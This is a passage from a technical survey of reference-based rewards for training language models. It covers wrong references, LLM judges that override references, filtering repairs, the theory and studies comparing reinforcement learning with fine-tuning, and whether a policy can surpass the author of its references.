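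All of these references are short or highly structured. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes an audit of 40 free-form training answers, in which 11 (27.5%) contained a clearly false or invented claim and 16 (40%) contained an error by a looser count. A single language model judged the answers and nobody validated its verdicts, so the paper calls the rate indicative. But long references generally have more errors per answer because they make more claims. If 2% of claims are wrong, an answer with 15 independent claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

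### Training on references known to be wrong

Some studies from 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong references well. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) randomly altered the answers to some of about 1,200 mathematics problems. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong, but with 90% wrong the policy did worse than one trained on a single correct example.

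Zhu and Kang dispute the strongest claims of this kind. Other researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as references and got results close to those from training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the wrong answers were in fact right. These answers had been marked wrong because the original reference listed only one of several correct answers or because the checker missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed these problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 with GRPO.

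A policy trained with every reference wrong scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 test than one trained with correct references, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format, so the wrong references taught it nothing useful beyond the format. The average loss was 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong and 9.8 with all wrong. The 10% case is closer to the error rates in the better datasets, and "destructive" is a strong word for its loss.

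The average reward was also 149% higher in training on wrong references than on correct ones, because the policy could easily repeat its own mistakes. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why some wrong references do more harm than others. They call a wrong reference active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. A wrong answer that the policy gives 30% of the time appears in 94% of groups of eight samples, while one that it gives 0.1% of the time appears in 0.8%. If no sample matches the wrong reference, the question is wasted but does no harm.

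Inactive references still make training less effective. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some of the references with text the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six tests was 24.8 before training, 44.5 after training with 10% of the references replaced, and 36.1 with 50% replaced. Part of the drop presumably comes from having fewer usable problems.

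Using random whole numbers as references lowered accuracy the most in Zhu and Kang's experiments, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. One possible reason is that the policy sometimes matches such a number by luck, and a single match among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9.

Tolerance also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced references with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of references replaced. A Llama model's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same whatever share of references was replaced, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones. The Qwen result is consistent with Zhu and Kang, since a policy can improve on the untrained model and still do worse than one trained on correct references.

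Errors that occur naturally also lower scores. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 BIRD questions before and after correction. Training on the original references led to scores 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test. Ye and colleagues trained a model on MedCalc-Bench and found that using the recomputed labels instead of the originals raised its score by 13.5 points on cases labelled by physicians. If these were the cases with the largest disagreements, the gain on ordinary cases was probably smaller.

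Changing the training algorithm didn't help much. With half of the references wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct references. One was the forward correction from Cai and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but a wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up.

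Yang and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, in which every wrong label affects training. Fine-tuning on a wrong reference raises its probability even if the policy would never have produced it. This suggests that reinforcement learning is safer when the errors are unlike anything the policy would write, but the advantage should shrink when the policy already makes the same mistakes. Zhu and Kang didn't fine-tune a model on their corrupted references, so their results can't settle the comparison. They studied only mathematics and SQL, and note that open-ended tasks remain untested. A reference paragraph with one false sentence may do less harm than a wrong number, because the policy still earns credit for matching the rest.

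### Judges that override the reference

A model verifier has its own knowledge of the subject, which may conflict with the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such conflicts by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of four collections: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school-level science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). In a random swap, they replaced the reference with another answer of the same type. For example, the actor Bing Russell became the reference for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, and the researchers kept it only if all the judges considered it wrong.

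For each question, GPT-4o wrote one sentence-length answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one. Thirteen judges then graded both answers against both references. The judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of which reasoned before answering. A verdict counted as correct if it followed the reference the judge received, even if that reference was false. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven of the judges lost when the reference was swapped.

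| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

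With the original references, most judges were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell less on PopQA, which mostly has "who" questions that still make sense after a swap. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in stronger models. Larger Llama and Qwen models were indeed sometimes worse than smaller ones, but GPT-5 and the larger reasoning model did better than this conclusion suggests.

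Three further tests indicate that the judges' own knowledge causes the failures. The loss almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched what the judge would have answered. Swapping in a famous person caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one. On FreshQA, losses were smallest for facts that change quickly, which a judge probably knows less well. A judge is therefore least likely to catch an outdated reference on the questions where references go out of date fastest.

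Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with better prompts for GPT-4o. The table shows the average loss over the four collections, calculated from their figures.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
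| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

None of the prompts removed the problem, nor did two other grading prompts from earlier work. Reasoning improved grading with plausible references but worsened it with random ones. In 50 cases where reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, GPT-4o explicitly used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

### When overriding helps

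Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error, which makes sense for evaluation against a trusted answer. In training, however, a judge that rejects an answer for repeating a false reference keeps the policy from being rewarded for a false claim. If the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong or outdated, the same behaviour penalises a correct answer.

When a judge's own answer differs from the reference, which of the two is more likely to be wrong depends on their error rates. Suppose a judge would answer 10% of questions wrongly, independently of errors in the references. If 2% of references are wrong, then the judge is wrong in about 84% of the cases where only one of the two is. If 27% are wrong, as in MedCalc-Bench, the reference is wrong in about 77% of such cases. A judge should therefore defer to carefully checked references, but its own knowledge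 can be useful when the references are poor.

To protect against a wrong reference, a judge would have to accept the true answer as well as reject the false one. The next table, calculated from Lee and colleagues' results on SciQ, shows the percentage of each kind of answer that a judge accepted when the reference was wrong.

| Judge | Random swap: false answer | Random swap: true answer | Plausible swap: false answer | Plausible swap: true answer |
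|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 | 60.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 | 99.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 57.9 | 94.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 59.2 |

With absurd references, GPT-4o rejected most true and false answers alike, so these questions would mostly be wasted in training. The Llama and Qwen models accepted the true answer more often than the false one. But real errors in references look more like the plausible swaps, and with those, all four judges accepted the false answer far more often than the true one. Qwen2.5-72B also accepted many true answers partly because it is lenient, since it accepted 31% of plausible false answers even when the reference was correct.

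A judge's knowledge is also least reliable on hard questions. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models grade answers without a reference. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 0.91 on questions it could answer itself and 0.35 on the rest. They attribute much of such gaps to the judges' tendency to call answers correct, but that doesn't make the verdicts any safer for checking references.

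### Repairs and the hard questions

One fix is to keep a reference only if several models, or several runs of one model, reach the same answer. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they recomputed labels, setting aside any case where fewer than four of five runs agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because models share mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

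The filter also removes hard questions. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of those from the harder AIME 2024 competition. Suppose a set as hard as AIME has 100 questions, 5 of them with wrong references. Dropping every question where the model's most common answer differs from the reference would remove about 70 questions with correct references to get rid of the 5 with wrong ones.

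Another repair is to drop questions that no sampled answer gets right, as Ma and colleagues did with Gemini's eight attempts per question. The TriviaQA audit offers some support. It found three wrong references, all among the 25 questions marked as answered incorrectly, and none among the 50 questions that some but not all versions of the model got right. But the other 22 questions marked as answered incorrectly had correct references. A model that solves a hard question 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so this filter can also drop hard questions whose references are correct.

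More seriously, this filter keeps a question when its wrong reference matches a common mistake, because some of the samples will match that reference. It therefore removes the wrong references that the policy would rarely have matched anyway and keeps the more harmful ones, which Yang and colleagues call active.

A verifier can also dispute the reference during training. Feng and colleagues' FactForm would allow this only when an answer fails to match. This helps when the reference is incomplete, but an answer that matches a false reference still passes. Yang and colleagues replace the reference with the policy's own most common answer if that answer has been stable over time and is becoming more frequent. With half of the references inactive, the average rose from 36.1 to 44.9. With 10% inactive, the average rose by only 0.4, and scores fell on three of the six tests.

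Their analysis assumes that the policy initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong reference. On a hard question, the policy may grow steadily more confident in a mistake, and the method would then overwrite a correct reference. Reducing a doubtful question's weight would be gentler than dropping or relabelling it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which the policy's own answers served as references. A verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved training when its verdicts adjusted each answer's weight in the vote, but made it worse when they determined which answers to discard.

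*Checking the Checkers* found that rechecking the labels was the only evidence-backed remedy for wrong references. Models can find disputed references and experts can settle them, as in Ye and colleagues' audit, so that hard questions with good references stay in the data. If experts disagree about an answer, they could write a second reference, whereas a filter based on agreement would probably discard the question.

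## Reinforcement learning against references compared with fine-tuning on them

A team with good references can either fine-tune a policy on them or use them to reward the policy's own answers. Fine-tuning needs no sampling and no reward, so reinforcement learning has to produce clearly better answers to be worth the extra work.

### When only an exact copy earns a reward

The strictest possible reward gives 1 to an answer identical to the reference and 0 to anything else. For a policy that answers without reasoning first, the identity behind VeriFree, the likelihood reward of Zhou and colleagues, makes the average reward J equal to the probability of the reference, π(a | x). Its gradient is

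∇J = π(a | x) × ∇ log π(a | x)

Fine-tuning follows ∇ log π(a | x) with a weight of 1, so on a single question both methods push the policy in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, the weight is proportional to the probability of the reference.

That effect is usually negligible. Suppose the policy gives each of the eight words in "Leaves look green because chlorophyll reflects green light" a probability of 0.3. The whole sentence then has a probability of about 0.00007, so the policy copies it about once in 15,000 answers. With eight answers per group, about one group in 1,900 contains a copy. In all the other groups, every answer earns 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

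Over many questions, the two methods' updates also differ in direction, because fine-tuning gives every reference the same weight, while an exact-match reward gives a reference with a probability of 0.5 about 7,600 times the weight of the leaf sentence. Nearly all of the exact-match update therefore comes from references that the policy is already fairly likely to write. This makes the method very poor at teaching anything new, but it also protects the policy from wrong references that it would never write.

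### Rewarding the reference's neighbours

Fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. As Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, point out, raising the probability of the reference lowers that of every alternative, whether it differs by one word or has nothing to do with the question. They wanted to use a graded score without the difficulties of reinforcement learning, so they turned the score into a probability distribution over answers:

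q(y) = e^(r(y, a)/τ) / Z

Here r is any measure of agreement with the reference, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how spread out they are. Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), draws answers from q and fine-tunes the model on them. At a temperature of 0, every draw is the reference, so RAML becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

In their experiments, Norouzi and colleagues set r to minus the edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. To choose a training target, the program first draws a number of edits and then a sentence that many edits from the reference. By their count, about 510,000 sentences are one edit away from an eight-word sentence if the vocabulary contains 30,000 words. With τ at 0.1, each of these is only e^(−10) times as probable as the reference, but together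 they are 23 times as probable. Norouzi and colleagues got their best results in speech recognition and translation with settings like this, where training rarely used the original reference, and they beat ordinary fine-tuning on both tasks.

It is surprising that RAML helps, because most of the neighbours it trains on are worse than the reference. Replacing "reflects" with "absorbs" takes one edit, as does replacing it with "returns", so RAML trains on the false sentence as often as on the true one. It probably helps because most words in each sample still come from the reference, and because the model is trained to continue correctly after a mistake. Neighbours chosen by similarity of meaning would be better, but it is hard to sample from a distribution based on that similarity.

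### Two directions from one target

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is 0 when they are identical, and swapping p and q changes its value. RAML minimises KL(q ‖ π). Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximises the average reward plus τ times the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. Substituting r = τ log q + τ log Z gives

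E_π[r] + τ H(π) = −τ KL(π ‖ q) + τ log Z

so this kind of reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ q). Both methods have the same ideal policy, which is q itself, and as τ falls to 0 that policy always writes the reference. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) extends the connection from whole answers to single tokens.

No real policy matches q exactly, and the two methods tolerate different kinds of mismatch. Suppose q gives probability 0.49 to each of two correct answers, A and B, and 0.02 to a wrong one. The table compares two imperfect policies.

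| Policy | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer | KL(q ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

By RAML's measure, the spread-out policy is much closer to the target because it covers both correct answers, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning favours the concentrated policy, which is almost always right but has nearly lost answer B. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning will keep more variety but make more mistakes than reinforcement learning. Whatever the reward, this preference for concentrated policies is part of the reason reinforcement learning loses correct answers that differ from the reference.

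RAML also learns from text drawn from a fixed distribution q, whereas reinforcement learning uses text drawn from a policy that changes with every update. *Better Long-Range Dependency By Bootstrapping A Mutual Information Regularizer* (2019) gives this as one reason RAML's gradient estimates are much less noisy. Norouzi and colleagues also noted that every earlier attempt to train directly on a score had started from a model already trained on references, because an untrained model almost never produces anything worth rewarding. Starting from a pretrained model now largely solves that problem.

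An advantage of reinforcement learning is that the policy trains on its own outputs. Fine-tuning trains the policy to predict each token from the reference's earlier tokens, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and one mistake can lead to others when the policy is used.

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, put all these methods into one family. A distribution q over answers is chosen to maximise

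E_q[R] − α KL(q ‖ π) + β H(q)

and the policy then learns from samples of q. The solution is

q(y) ∝ e^((α log π(y) + R(y)) / (α + β))

When α is close to 0 and β is 1, training is equivalent to fine-tuning if the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the reference and minus infinity for everything else, and to RAML if the reward is softer. When α is larger, the policy's own probabilities influence which answers it learns from, as in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues gradually shifted training from fine-tuning towards wider exploration, and report better results than earlier methods in translation, summarization and learning a game from examples.

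The formula also roughly describes GRPO's target. GRPO usually has no entropy bonus and instead penalizes distance from the starting policy. With β at 0, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, an answer's target probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/α). If an excellent answer starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 1 while all others earn 0, then with α at 0.1 its probability rises about 22,000-fold but reaches only 2%. This kind of training mostly changes how often the policy gives answers it could already write. Fine-tuning can teach it answers it would never have produced, which helps if the references are good but is a risk if they are bad.

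### Three studies that tried both

The studies behind the BLEU reward, RLVRR and PrefBERT each also fine-tuned their starting models on references for comparison. In the table, longer fine-tuning means 1,250 updates instead of one pass over the data in the BLEU study, and 100,000 examples instead of 10,000 in the RLVRR study. The PrefBERT figures are GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5. The others are averages over different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

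| Study and starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Longer fine-tuning | Overlap reward | RLVRR or PrefBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU: Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | – |
| BLEU: Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | – |
| BLEU: Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | – |
| RLVRR: Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 31.6 | 39.8 |
| RLVRR: Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
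| RLVRR: tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 46.3 |
| PrefBERT: tuned Qwen2.5-3B | 3.59 | 2.59 | – | 3.37 | 3.98 |
| PrefBERT: tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.21 | 2.57 | – | 2.62 | 3.74 |

Rewarding overlap doesn't look better than fine-tuning. In Chang and colleagues' main results, GRPO with a BLEU reward beat fine-tuning by 4.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B and lost by 1.0 on Llama. But in an appendix they gave fine-tuning as many updates as GRPO, and it then beat BLEU on all four benchmarks for both Qwen models. It also equalled GRPO with the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B and beat it by 1.5 points on Qwen2.5-3B. Chang and colleagues call BLEU "largely competitive" with this longer fine-tuning, which is fair for Qwen2.5-7B but generous for Qwen2.5-3B, where BLEU trails by 3.9 points.

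In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward scored 2.9 to 4.7 points below fine-tuning on all three models. RLVRR beat fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts by 3.2 to 4.4 points, a solid result because each figure is an average of three runs. Its lead over fine-tuning on ten times as much data was only 0.6 to 1.5 points, though Jiang and colleagues write that RLVRR "substantially outperforms" it. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on the larger dataset did better on one of the five benchmarks, FollowBench, by 56.3 to 54.6. The pattern held when Llama3-70B wrote the references and checks instead of GPT-4o-mini. RLVRR then averaged 28.9 on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.3 for fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and 24.8 on 10,000.

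PrefBERT's advantage is much larger. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's rating by one point, leaving it below every model of that size that they trained with reinforcement learning. On the smaller model, fine-tuning did slightly better than the BERTScore reward, which reached 2.47.

The references seem to be the main reason. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 3.90 to 2.19 on the questions from Reddit but only from 3.75 to 3.32 on Alpaca, where an OpenAI model had written the references. Li and colleagues blame the casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit posts, and say fine-tuning remains valuable with good references. But their human raters gave the fine-tuned model 1.4 on Alpaca, its lowest score on any of the three datasets, which complicates this explanation.

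Still, bad references explain why reinforcement learning did less damage to the larger model than fine-tuning did. The ROUGE-L score barely rose in training, so the model's writing probably didn't change much. This can't be relied on, because the smaller model got nearly as much worse with ROUGE-L as with fine-tuning.

### Unequal conditions

None of the studies trained both methods on equal terms. The BLEU study gave each method one pass over 5,000 prompts. A GRPO update used 32 answers to four prompts, while a fine-tuning update used 32 references, so GRPO made 1,250 updates and fine-tuning about 156. Equalising the number of updates raised fine-tuning's average on Qwen2.5-7B from 40.0 to 45.8, a gain larger than BLEU's lead. Chang and colleagues warn that no set-up is strictly fair, because the two methods optimise so differently.

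The starting model matters too. Llama had already been fine-tuned on the whole pool of prompts, so its row in the table compares reinforcement learning after fine-tuning with more fine-tuning. One more pass of fine-tuning helped, but 1,250 more updates gave a lower score than one pass. The models in the PrefBERT study were already tuned, so weak references could harm them more.

Learning rates, which set the size of each update, differed even more. Fine-tuning used a rate 5 times that of GRPO in the BLEU study, 10 times in the PrefBERT study and 40 times in the RLVRR study. Higher rates are normal for fine-tuning, but the difference makes the results on general knowledge hard to interpret.

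Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, while RLVRR raised them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2 before training, 70.9 after fine-tuning and 75.7 after RLVRR. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.4 points from fine-tuning and Llama lost 4.0, and both gained about a point with RLVRR. Jiang and colleagues treat this as evidence that RLVRR generalises better.

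Some of the loss may come from the amount of training. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples for three passes takes about 2,300 updates at the high learning rate. With 10,000 examples it takes about 230, and Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was then higher, at 75.2, almost the same as with RLVRR. GRPO with random rewards still left the score at 74.3, so a policy may keep its knowledge at GRPO's low learning rate whatever the reward. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples at a lower learning rate would show how much of the loss is due to fine-tuning itself.

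Jiang and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the references on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones. The fine-tuned model had the higher BLEU only on the training prompts, which the researchers interpreted as memorisation. But similarity of meaning was lower on the new prompts for both models, falling from 0.85 to 0.76 for the fine-tuned one and from 0.84 to 0.78 for the RLVRR-trained one, and the difference between them was small.

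RLVRR also had more information to learn from. It used three references per question and a set of checks, whereas fine-tuning used one reference. RLVRR did almost as well with a single reference, so the extra references don't explain the difference in results. But nobody fine-tuned the model on all three.

The cost of the extra training data depends on who writes it. Jiang and colleagues paid about $8 for 20,000 additional references from GPT-4o-mini, so 90,000 more would cost about $37. Their GRPO runs for the 3-billion-parameter model took 122 seconds per update on eight GPUs. If each batch of 128 counts generated answers, as in the BLEU study, a run has 625 updates and takes about 21 hours. When a cheap model writes the references, fine-tuning on ten times as many is a natural alternative, and RLVRR's 0.6-point lead on the 3-billion-parameter model is small for the computing time required.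 When doctors or lawyers write them, a method that gets more out of 10,000 references could be well worth the computing time.

### How judges treat length

Language models that grade answers tend to prefer long ones, but which method this benefits varies between studies. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model wrote the shortest answers, averaging 146 words against 258 for the PrefBERT-trained model, so GPT-4 may have rated the fine-tuned model too low. But the human raters, who disliked excessive length, still put it last, at 1.93 out of 5. They found its answers vague, and it sometimes wrote only that it didn't know.

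In the BLEU study, the fine-tuned Qwen models wrote the longest answers, so any preference for length in the judging would favor fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues don't report answer lengths after the longer fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from length. Their human readers compared BLEU only with the reward model. Chang and colleagues do report that the BLEU-trained policy was more factual than the fine-tuned one on two sets of questions and scored higher on creative tasks, 66.7 against 60.4. The 60.4 comes from a single pass of fine-tuning, so it too may understate what fine-tuning can do.

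On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, RLVRR scored 33.6 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 30.0 for fine-tuning on the same prompts and 32.3 for fine-tuning on ten times as many. An example from the same study shows why the correction is needed. Asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, the fine-tuned model replied in one sentence that it had become Meta Platforms in 2021. The BLEU-trained policy wrote a long paragraph saying that the legal name hadn't changed.

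### Learning from the policy's own text

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the text it produces. They sampled answers from the RLVRR-trained policy and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 3-billion-parameter base model on them. This copy averaged 29.2, compared with 26.7 for a model fine-tuned on the references and 31.1 for the RLVRR policy. Fine-tuning on answers sampled from the reference-tuned model gave only 25.0.

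Ordinary fine-tuning therefore recovered more than half of RLVRR's advantage when it used text other than the references. That text may have been better than the references, or it may have been easier for the base model to learn because it was closer to the model's own writing. Either way, producing it requires running the reinforcement learning first.

### Learning a reward from expert answers

Developers can train a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish expert answers from the policy's, and reward the policy for answers the discriminator classifies as expert. This avoids having to choose a measure of agreement. Tan and colleagues mention several text generators from 2017 and 2018 trained this way.

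Let e(y) be the probability that an expert gives answer y to a question, and D(y) the discriminator's estimate that an expert wrote it. A perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and policy answers would output

D(y) = e(y) / (e(y) + π(y))

If the reward is log(D/(1 − D)), it equals log(e(y)/π(y)), where e(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that experts and the policy give answer y. An answer that experts give 60% of the time and the policy 20% gets a reward of 1.1, and one that experts give 1% of the time and the policy 20% gets −3.0. The policy's average reward is −KL(π ‖ e), so maximising it favours a policy that concentrates on some of the experts' answers. Fine-tuning on expert answers minimises KL(e ‖ π), which favours a policy that covers all of them.

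A discriminator is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which differences matter. A stock opening such as "Certainly!" barely changes a BLEU score, but a discriminator would soon penalize it if experts never used it. For the same reason, it will reward any trait that distinguishes the experts' answers, including their length and typing errors.

A discriminator also goes out of date as the policy changes. RIVAL, a subtitle translation system, retrained its reward model for this reason, and its policy then got higher grades than a fine-tuned model. But GPT-4o was both the expert and the grader, so this is weak evidence that adversarial training beats fine-tuning.

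### What a fair test needs

Both methods should start from the same model and use the same references, including any extra ones written for the reward. Each should get its own search over learning rates and training lengths, with the best run chosen on held-out prompts using a measure that isn't part of the reward. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of references and again at equal total cost would show when reinforcement learning is worth using, since experts' time and computing time have very different prices. Repeating the comparison with weak and strong references would test the explanation for the PrefBERT results.

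Human readers should compare the answers without knowing which method produced them, and the report should give the answers' length. The comparison should also include tests of general knowledge. It should count how many different correct answers each policy still gives, because the theory predicts that reinforcement learning will lose more of them than fine-tuning will.

The most useful addition would be a low-compute control that fine-tunes the starting policy on its own best answers, using the reward to pick the best of eight for each prompt. This uses the reward and the policy's own outputs, but not the repeated sampling and negative updates of reinforcement learning. If it did as well as GRPO, developers could get the benefit of a reference-based reward from ordinary fine-tuning.

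## Whether a model can surpass the author of its references

If a large commercial model writes references for a much smaller policy, matching that model would already be a success. The author's level is more of a limit when the policy is nearly as good as the author, or when the references come from experts whose answers are no better than a current model's. There is some evidence of this problem with expert references in translation and medicine.

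### The argument for a ceiling

Let s(a, y) be a similarity score between the reference a and an answer y. ROUGE-L, BLEU and cosine similarity all reach their maximum when the two texts are identical, so for every answer

s(a, y) ≤ s(a, a) = 1

An answer that is better than the reference must differ from it, so it will usually score lower than a copy of it. For example, adding "and absorbs red and blue light" to the reference "Leaves look green because chlorophyll reflects green light" improves it by explaining what happens to the other colours. But ROUGE-L gives the longer answer 2 × 8 / (8 + 14), or 0.73, while the false answer, in which chlorophyll absorbs green light, gets 0.875. BLEU also scores the false answer higher, at 0.59 against 0.51.

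A model verifier gives a fuller answer that agrees with the reference a reward of 1, the same as a plain one. If all eight answers in a GRPO group agree with the reference, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing more from that question. If the policy is right where the author was wrong, its answer disagrees with the reference and earns 0.

A likelihood reward is highest when the policy is certain to write the reference. Checks are less restrictive because the model that writes them can add requirements that the reference doesn't meet. But once an answer passes every check, its reward can't increase.

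In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that fine-tuning on references caps a model's quality at that of its training data.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the best possible policy under the reward on the training questions. Few policies reach that optimum, and a policy might still do better than the references' author on new questions.

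### Three replies

One reply is that many rewards compare only the conclusion, which leaves the policy free to reason as it likes. The author of a reference may have copied it from a textbook or spent a day working it out. A policy that learns to reach such answers unaided in a minute could well do better than the author on new questions. This argument works for short answers. An essay or a page of advice often has no separate conclusion, and most rewards for such answers compare the whole text.

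The errors of many authors may also average out. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right 78% of the time, and with five experts 84%. A policy has no access to such a vote, but if authors make scattered mistakes on similar questions, it earns the most reward by giving the answer that most authors would give.

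Something similar holds for cosine similarity. If u is the answer's vector, v₁ to vₖ are the vectors of k references, and all have length 1, the average reward is

(1/k) × Σᵢ cos(u, vᵢ) = u · ( (1/k) × Σᵢ vᵢ )

An answer's average similarity to several references is highest when its vector points towards the average of the reference vectors, where habits peculiar to one author partly cancel. Lin's rule of taking the best score over several references removes this benefit, because an exact copy of the worst reference then scores as high as a copy of the best. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that the authors share, which is a concern when they are all language models.

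The third reply is that a strong policy may generalise past weak supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

which is 0 if the strong model only equals its teacher and 1 if the teacher's errors do no harm. The strong models consistently beat their teachers. With an extra training term that let the model keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, although its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is probably the closest of their tasks to judging free-form text.

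The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to show it what the task is. In 2024 Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a related result for an idealised setting with squared errors:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

A student that reproduced every label exactly would be no better than the labels' author. This is a problem for reference-based rewards, because they reward the policy for removing its disagreement with the references. If the same result holds for these rewards, a policy surpasses the author only as long as it fails to match the references fully, and longer training could erase the advantage.

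Differences in what the policies already knew may also explain why Qwen models were less affected by deliberately inserted wrong references than a Llama model was. But those tasks had short answers, and using a weaker model's essays as references would be a different kind of supervision.

### Five authors for one policy

Chang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on free-form answers, because they varied who wrote the references and kept the BLEU reward the same.

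In their comparison with Chatbot Arena users' choices, references from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave 60.9% agreement, worse than always choosing the longer answer. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%. So the reference author's ability matters for ranking other models' answers, at least across a range this wide.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B five times on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores, each time with references from a different author. The untrained model averaged 34.3 on the four benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the average length of each author's references across the full pool of 50,000 prompts, which the paper doesn't report for Llama.

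| Author of the references | Policy's average after training | Tokens per reference |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 400 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 | 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 | 400 |
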